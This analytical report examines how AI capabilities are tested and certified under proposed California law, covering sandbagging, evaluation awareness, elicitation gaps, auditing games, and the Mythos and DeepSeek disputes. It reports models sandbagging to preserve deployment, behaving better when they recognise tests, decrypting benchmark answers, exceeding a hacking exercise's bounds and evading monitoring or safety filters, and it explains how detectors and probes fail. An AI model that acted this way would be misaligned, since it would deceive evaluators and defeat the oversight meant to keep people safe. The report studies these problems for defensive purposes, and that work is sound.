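AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would write part of this into law by strengthening SB 53. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign its evaluators only to large frontier developers, those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, a tenth of the figure in SB 27. Mowshowitz reports that the bill would also lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations.

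Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluator, so a developer could not simply choose a more agreeable one or go without. This is the main difference from Anthropic's arrangement, in which Anthropic invited METR, set the terms and could withdraw part of the work, as it did with the compute check. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator assigned by the state would have less reason to worry about that.

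The bill would also require a risk assessment before internal use, which would give evaluators a written claim to check earlier. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are at imminent risk, and the definition would cover loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. This reporting matters for certificates that lapse after a serious incident, which are of little use if the assessor never hears about the incident. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face.

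Singer and colleagues expect that California will have to strengthen its supply of assessors. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year. Keeping a team of that size at each of five developers all year would take 12 or 13 people, but METR's team studied only one question. Covering hacking, biological weapons, security and internal use as well would take several times as many people, with skills that the developers themselves are competing to hire.

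## Models that hide or fail to show their capabilities

The hospital certificate rests on 60 failed attempts, which an agency will read as evidence that the model cannot break into the network. The model may in fact have been able to do it, for one of three reasons:

- The assessor elicited its ability badly, with clumsy instructions, poor tools or too little time.
- The developer arranged for it to perform below its ability, either to pass the test or as a side effect of a safeguard.
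- The model itself underperformed, because of a habit it acquired in training or because it worked out that a high score would have consequences.

Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", whether the developer designs it or the model does it unprompted. Either way, the assessor gets the same record of failures.

### What a pass proves

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model is capable of something dangerous, given that it passed a test for it:

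P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) / P(pass)

Suppose that 20 per cent of models have the capability, that the test catches 90 per cent of the capable models that try, and that all other models pass. Of 1,000 models, 200 are capable. The test catches 180 of them and misses 20, which pass along with the 800 harmless models. The probability that a model which passed is capable is therefore

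20 / 820 ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that half of the capable models successfully hide the capability. Those 100 all pass. The test catches 90 of the 100 that try and misses 10, so the probability becomes

110 / 910 ≈ 12.1%

A pass that seemed to cut the risk from 20 per cent to about 2 has cut it only to about 12. Making the test more sensitive barely helps:

| Share of capable models that hide it | Risk after a pass, if the test catches 90% of those that try | If it catches 99% |
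| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 11.2% |
| All | 20% | 20% |

To support a certificate, the assessor has to justify the assumption that the model tried. The rule of three depends on this assumption. If the model is holding back, 6,000 failures are no better evidence of inability than 60. A model that hides its ability well gets the same scores as a model without it, so the assessor needs evidence other than the scores.

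Weak elicitation affects a different part of the calculation by lowering the share of capable models that the test catches. If poor tools reduce that share to 50 per cent and no model hides anything, a model that passes still has a 100 / 900, or about 11 per cent, chance of being capable. This risk is nearly as high as with widespread hiding, but an assessor can reduce it with more work.

### The elicitation gap

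The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what a skilled, persistent user could get from it. In Project Naptime, a well-known case, Google's security researchers gave language models better tools for finding software flaws. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), a model that had done poorly in an earlier test could, with these tools, exploit 71 per cent of the same vulnerabilities on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

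METR found in 2024 that on certain tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation made far more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites this result and argues that a capability claim which omits the elicitation is a claim about only one test configuration. That configuration includes how much text the model may generate. *How good is Mythos?* notes that results on a simulated network attack used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) vary considerably with this limit, which is why AISI plots scores against it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 of the attack's 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. An assessor who made one short attempt might have certified the model as noticeably less capable.

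Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers test the model without its safeguards and put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would. It concedes that there is no clear stopping point, because some further improvement is always possible. The paper considers it too conservative, and a poor use of effort, for testers to deliberately outdo any likely attacker.

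Outside assessors often have much less time than an attacker. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, Anthropic gave it access to the model for 10 business days. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Such an assessment may be enough to confirm that a model continues an existing trend, but it is not enough to find an ability that the developer has missed.

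### Underperformance by design

Developers sometimes limit a model's performance openly and with good intentions. Anthropic sells Fable 5 with safeguards that refuse some requests or pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this caused problems for outside evaluators. In Anthropic's programming tool, answers did not show which model had written them, so evaluators had to search the logs. Evaluators who connected to the model directly got a refusal, and had to either send the task to the weaker model or score it as a failure.

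When safeguards hide a model's capabilities, the remedy is to test a version without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that the company keeps a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, and that outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

A developer may also honestly report that it has removed a dangerous ability when the model still has it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that a shallow attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may teach it to underperform while the knowledge remains. A dishonest developer could try to produce the same result on purpose, and an assessor who sees only the model's answers has little chance of telling the two cases apart. Access to training records would help the assessor in both cases.

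### Sandbagging by the model itself

The first sandbagging studies, in 2024, showed that models could underperform when told to or given a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical paper that compares research on AI scheming with old attempts to teach apes language, describes two of them. In one, Teun van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, but answered correctly under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

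These studies showed that the models could hide their capabilities, but not that they were inclined to. One model was following an instruction to do so, and the researchers had given the other a goal and a threat to that goal.

Evidence from ordinary testing is mixed. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview of the research, reports that when the testing company Apollo Research examined Meta's Muse Spark, the model sandbagged to preserve its deployment. It also named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". UK AISI searched its past test runs, across many models and tasks, and found no sandbagging, but it did find some models that recognised the test and some that quietly avoided a task without refusing it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging either. These searches are good evidence that overt sandbagging is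 rare, but weaker evidence about skilful sandbagging, because nobody knew how much of it such a search would catch.

### A test of the testers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied this with an auditing game. A red team prepared five models. It trained two to sandbag, or underperform, unless they received a particular input, which let a referee confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It had the models' weights, their test records and a small model that it knew was not sandbagging. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to both sandbagging models and no more than 50 per cent to each of the others.

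In a second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. These were its overall estimates:

| Model | What it was | Estimated chance of sandbagging, round one | Round two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
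| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first round and two in the second. After the first round it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. An agency that followed its advice would have rejected three honest models and approved one that was hiding its ability. The rules may have pushed the team towards extreme figures, but they do not explain why it suspected the wrong models.

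The blue team's most instructive mistake was about Yew, a copy of the small model the team already had as its honest reference, with filler added to make it look larger. The team expected more from a model of that apparent size and mistook its ordinary errors for deception. Assessors of frontier models could easily make the same mistake, since they also expect a new model to do well.

False alarms this frequent would make a detector hard to use even if it missed very few of the models that hide a capability. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 models hide one. If a detector flags 90 of those but also 30 per cent of the other 900, it flags 360 models in all, and three-quarters of the flags are wrong. The agency could use the flags to decide which models to examine further, but not which to refuse.

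The game provides limited evidence. Even counting an easier practice game, it involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to give a detection rate. In the practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The red team also trained models directly to underperform, which resembles a dishonest developer's behaviour more than a model underperforming for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues think a model that reasons about its strategy might be easier to catch, or harder if it adapts to the assessor's methods.

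### Evaluation awareness

A model can underperform in tests but not in real use if it can tell the two apart. Recognising tests is called evaluation awareness, and models have become good at it. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks and asked which came from tests. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best model scored 0.83.

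In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models, 746 newer records and questions chosen to suit each model. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. They also assume that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

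System cards give some idea of how often models mention, unprompted, that they are being tested. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 20 per cent of the time early in training and 80 per cent by the end. In a talk published as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn described an experiment in which researchers removed every training example that mentioned a test, and awareness of being tested still rose. He expects the same at any company that trains models with reinforcement learning.

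A model can also notice that it is being tested without saying so in its text. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's internal activity, as well as its text, for signs of this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card, reports that 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed clear signs, and that in about six out of seven of those turns the text contained no hint of it.

Anthropic later adopted a stricter measure, which counts a conversation only if the model's awareness of being evaluated appears to have shaped one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports figures of 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The user objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. This is a serious objection, because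 readers cannot correct a result without knowing the size and direction of its error.

Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a much larger effect in an outside experiment. In a task that tempted models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment took a few days and tested one change to one environment, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the contrast between the two versions is large.

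Tests can also overstate how dangerous or capable a model is. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of models with public weights, notes that a model may comply more readily with harmful requests if it thinks nothing real is at stake. Awareness of being tested can raise scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research test, found its encrypted answers and decrypted them.

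Most of these studies examine models' behaviour rather than their capabilities, and a model that cheats less when watched is not necessarily hiding a skill. But the studies weaken the usual argument that a model made a real effort because it could not tell it was being tested. Apollo concluded from early versions of Opus 4.6 that it would need substantial further experiments to learn much about the model's alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI now disagree over whether newer models behaved better in AISI's hacking tests because of better training or because they recognised the tests.

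### Getting a model to try

Further training has the best record of revealing hidden capabilities. In the second round of AISI's game, the blue team restored Cedar's full ability by training it on a single correct answer to a question from the test. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points. Training on a different test failed on Oak, which underperformed on only one test, and training the models not to refuse had no effect on either model.

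The method removes sandbagging better than it detects it. One example also raised honest Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, and the reference model gained as much on a reasoning test. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) explains that such results are ambiguous because good enough examples can teach a model a new capability as well as bring out one it already had. An assessor needs to tell these apart to know whether the developer lied, but not to know what an attacker could do with the weights, because the attacker can train the model too.

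UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes two further practical limits of the method. Outside testers do not always have the access they need to train a model, and perfect examples are hard to write for messy, open-ended tasks. Planning an attack on a real hospital is such a task, so the method may work least well for the most dangerous capabilities.

Examining models' internals has given useful but fragile results. The blue team used probes, simple programs trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity that go with deception. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar on many tests, but they also flagged harmless habits in Baobab and Oak, and the team did not trust the results enough to act on them. In separate work, AISI found that probes did worse on models trained to sandbag than on models told to do so. Suppressing evaluation awareness has a similar weakness.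 In Opus 4.6, it reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on awareness the model did not mention.

A third approach makes tests resemble real use. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, OpenAI built tests from real conversations with identifying details removed, and models could barely tell them from ordinary use. Simply adding typing errors and a plausible reason for the request also helped. The benefit will fade if developers train on the new tests, so an assessor has to keep them private. The approach is also hard to extend to dangerous capabilities, because there is no large collection of, for example, real AI-assisted attacks on hospitals to copy.

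Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking exercise, as was its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default. The sealed environment it now uses is safer for people outside it, but probably easier for a model to recognise as a test.

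### Margins, monitoring and withdrawal

If an assessor cannot close the elicitation gap, an agency can allow for it with a safety margin, acting at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) argued that testers should use the best available enhancements and that the margin should be large enough to cover later ones.

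Suppose an agency would refuse a model that let novices hack into a hospital in 30 per cent of attempts. If better tools could triple the success rate during the six months that the certificate lasts, the agency should set its limit at 10 per cent. It would have to estimate that factor of three from past cases, and an improvement like Project Naptime's could exceed it. A safety margin also doesn't prevent sandbagging, because a model that hides its ability may score zero, which is below any limit the agency could set.

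Developers are vague about their safety margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 25 per cent for its treatment of improvements after training, because the framework mentioned a "safety buffer" without explaining how the company had set it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have shown that it had. He also doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Unless a developer says beforehand what score would show that a model has crossed a threshold, nobody can tell whether the developer has moved its margin.

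Monitoring after release can catch behaviour that a test may miss because it is rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with AI programming agents. The agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 per cent of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2 per cent. A test with 60 independent attempts would have about a 30 per cent chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of attempts.

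But monitoring detects only the behaviour it is designed to look for, and only in the records collected. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing material for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor how they use the model.

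New evidence should change the certificate. Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after the incidents. An outside certificate needs rules, set in advance, for how to respond to such evidence. If anyone gets the capability out of the same version under the certified conditions, the claim that the model lacks it is false and the certificate should end at once. Evidence that the model recognised the tests weakens support for the claim without disproving it, so suspending the certificate until a new test would be proportionate.

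### Certifying the model or its safeguards

These difficulties have led to disagreement over whether assessors should ever certify that a model lacks a capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to know that elicitation was as good as it could be. Tests also rule out less when powerful models get nearly everything right. According to the system card quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026), Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of Anthropic's automated tests, so they no longer helped to rule out a higher level of autonomy.

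Google DeepMind's standard suggests that a certificate needs only a good reason to think that no likely attacker will draw more capability from the model than the assessor did while the certificate is valid, rather than proof of an absolute limit. An assessor can provide this by matching the attacker's effort. This works when the problem is weak elicitation, because people can compare the assessor's tools, time and skill with the attacker's, but it does not work when a model hides its capabilities, because more effort of the same kind will produce the same failures.

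The alternative is to assume that the model has the capability and certify that its safeguards would stop people from using it. The worked example shows the attraction. If half of the capable models hide their ability, a pass leaves a 12.1 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. Safeguards that hold in four cases out of five would reduce the chance of a dangerous model with failed safeguards to

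12.1% × 0.2 ≈ 2.4%

which is what the test seemed to deliver when every model tried. Moderately good safeguards could therefore make up for the whole problem of hiding, as long as they fail independently of what the model can do.

Anthropic already does this in part. It judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher biological threshold, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. For hacking, it chose a wider safety margin, accepting that its filters would block some harmless requests.

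A claim that safeguards work is still partly a claim that no serious way around them exists. Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but someone may still find one. A filter that screens users' requests is easier to test than a model's hidden abilities, though, because there is no obvious reason it would work differently during an assessment. Assessors can also pay large numbers of people to attack it.

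When the danger comes from the model itself, an assessor cannot multiply the two probabilities as if they were independent, because a more capable model may also be better at defeating its safeguards. In fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a task. Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

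When a model is hosted and the attacker is human, it seems better to certify the safeguards and use the capability test as supporting evidence. Models with downloadable weights still need a certificate that the capability is absent, since users can remove the safeguards. To certify these models, the assessor should have full access to the weights and train the model as an attacker would, which is also the method that worked best in AISI's game.

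## Disputes over what a model can do

Assessors can disagree even when a model has not deliberately underperformed and everyone has the same results. In the hospital example, they might argue about the measurement, such as whether the model had suitable tools in its 60 attempts. They might accept the result but disagree about what it implies for real attacks, because a simulated network may be easier or harder to break into than a real one. Or they might agree on both and still set different limits, since one agency may tolerate a 5 per cent success rate and another may not. Better testing can settle the first kind of dispute and often narrows the second, but it cannot settle the third, which depends on how much risk people will accept.

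### Mythos Preview and the charge of hype

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* accepted some of the results but said the announcement "smells overhyped". Outsiders could not evaluate the model, and it was unclear under what conditions it had found software flaws or how much people had helped. Others noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe had followed its launch. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was "50/50" on the question, although he had presented an explainer video on the model's dangers.

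Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made the argument easier to work through by separating two skills that an attacker needs. One is finding a weakness in software, and the other is exploiting it, or working out how to use it to crash or take control of a program.

For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

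Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had seemed equal for two reasons. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, so those tests could not separate them. Newer, harder benchmarks showed the gap. AISI also tested a newer version, which completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10, as ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported. No model had completed the second attack before.

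The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its partners to use the model to search for flaws. If a company finds 3.6 times as many flaws after spending ten times as much on the search, its new tool may be no better than the old one.

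Epoch AI also found evidence that earlier tools were already good. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

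This mostly resolves the dispute over measurement, and in Anthropic's favour on the point that mattered most to its decision to restrict the model. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities was one of the main reasons for the restriction. They were most worried that it could combine several exploits into a complete attack.

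It is less certain that these capabilities would lead to real harm. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from its predecessors, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* concluded from the same tests that it could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Epoch AI expects that wide release would force defenders to fix flaws much faster. The lack of visible disruption after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence against this, because GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at exploitation than the April version of Mythos Preview.

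Much of the argument about hype concerned whether the model was a leap, which is a poor guide to whether Anthropic should have restricted it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that the model was not a break in the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its hacking ability had reached a frightening level. He was right to separate the two questions, because a model that follows the trend can still be dangerous.

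### Biology and the higher threshold

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 and its successors as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, although it found the judgement about the higher threshold much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

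Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work with Mythos 5.2 on a demanding research problem. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new. Pessimists can point out that the expert labour the model replaces has nearly doubled, while optimists can reply that the resulting plans would probably fail. Mowshowitz describes such decisions as ultimately a matter of "vibes", though he agrees with Anthropic's conclusion.

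*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion about the previous version. It accepts that the model probably fell short of the higher threshold but objects that fewer than ten experts may have supplied most of the evidence, with only three assessing chemical weapons. In one automated test, people had two to three hours while the model was allowed about $50 worth of text, which the post estimates gave the people 2 to 10 times the model's resources. It also criticises Anthropic for not disclosing any outside assessment of these risks, although the company had sought one for other risks.

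Some of the disagreement is about how to define the thresholds. Anthropic reworded the higher threshold in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. A model that made novel weapons easier to produce in some other way might stay below the threshold.

Other critics think Anthropic is too alarmed. *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* accuses the company of "ungrounded rhetoric" and fear-mongering about biology. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities they could not find anywhere else. Neither side can test this decisively, because it would be unethical to ask volunteers to make a weapon. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that biological capability is likely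 to cause more confusion than hacking did because it is harder to observe and measure.

### A trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a decisive experiment is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Neither group received training in the techniques.

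The main test was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). That difference could easily be due to chance.

But the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, and the tasks proved much harder than that. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level:

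n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For the planned rates, the study needed about 72 people in each group, close to the number it recruited. It would have needed about 350 in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and a larger share of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main test.

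The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, even though such models had outperformed experts on written biology tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. The trial provides a baseline and a design that others can repeat with later models, but it did not test those models. They may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

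The trial also concerns novices, so it is relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold but provides almost no evidence about the higher one, which concerns replacing experts. Even for novices, the lack of practical skills that held participants back may offer limited protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on attackers' inexperience.

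### What DeepSeek's figure measured

The dispute over DeepSeek was about the resources used to train its models. In December 2024 the Chinese company's technical report on its V3 model gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. The next month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many commentators took the figure as the cost of catching up with American laboratories.

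DeepSeek's report stated that its training cost figure for V3 left out earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history, which is compatible with a final training run costing about 1 per cent as much. Dario Amodei argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 roughly fitted the existing trend of falling costs.

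At his Senate hearing to become Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick said he did not believe DeepSeek had acted "all above board". In June 2025 Reuters reported a senior American official's allegation that the company had obtained large volumes of Nvidia's H100 chips despite US export controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

Outsiders can at least check whether the published figures fit together. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

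6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. Each chip therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 35 per cent of its peak at the usual precision. Much of the training ran at lower precision, where the peak is twice as high, so the true share was probably nearer 17 per cent. Either share is achievable. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count from the public weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek's figures for the token count and chip-hours.

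DeepSeek's total was about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Even with a fifth more for reasoning training, the company would have had to understate its compute by a factor of 2.5 for the model to have reached the threshold. The dispute mattered far more for export controls, where the question was which chips the company had and how it got them, which can't be calculated from the compute total.

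### When the test decides the answer

Two honest assessors can rank the same models differently because they chose different tests. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, models repair faults in real software and automated tests check the repairs. OpenAI helped create the benchmark but said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives two reasons: some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

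These flaws push scores in opposite directions, and they interact. If 50 of the 500 tasks reject any repair that differs from the original programmer's, a model that solves every task in its own way scores 90 per cent. A weaker model that remembers the original repairs can pass those 50 as well. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory.

A sound benchmark may not measure what matters to a particular user. Two models might tie on an index that combines many benchmarks, but one might do much better when a research group tries both on its own projects and grades the work by hand. An agency that wants to know whether AI can take over research should probably give the group's result more weight, although it would reflect the standards of only one group.

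Narrow tests produce more dramatic errors. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal claimed in a headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* criticises the claim for relying on a benchmark for a single type of website flaw and on a Chinese security company's account of its own product. Other benchmarks put Mythos and a specialised version of GPT-5.5 well ahead.

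### Who gains from exaggeration

A developer that overstates a model's capabilities may attract customers and investors, and may persuade legislators to adopt rules that are expensive for its rivals. Understating them may let it avoid safeguards, delays and liability. A company can have both motives at once, because a model is easiest to sell when it sounds powerful but falls just short of every threshold.

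Anthropic lost sales by restricting Mythos Preview, which makes its warning more credible than a boast that lost it no revenue. The restriction does not prove the warning was sincere, because scarcity can also be good publicity.

DeepSeek gained prestige from reporting a low cost, and if it had used forbidden chips, it would also have had a motive to hide them. American officials who wanted tighter export controls had a motive to believe it had used them. Amodei supported those controls and ran a competitor. Safety organisations can gain funding from alarming findings, while an assessor that depends on a developer for access may prefer reassuring ones. An agency can use such motives to decide whose figures to check first, but not to determine which figures are wrong.

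### Burden of proof

The biology trial shows how much the burden of proof can matter. Suppose a law requires stronger safeguards for any model that at least doubles novices' success on a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues ranged from 0.74 to 2.62 times, which neither establishes nor rules out a doubling, so whether the safeguards applied would depend on whether the regulator or the developer had to prove its case.

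| Who must prove what | What the trial shows | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency must show that the model at least doubles success | The effect could be as low as 0.74 | No extra safeguards |
| The developer must show that it does not | The effect could be as high as 2.62 | Extra safeguards |

If the law set the line at a threefold increase, the developer could meet its burden with the same data.

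Under the rule in the second row, a model counts as having a capability if tests cannot rule it out. Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, adding stronger protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for helping people make weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues also included Opus 4, and its results would not have ruled out a doubling either.

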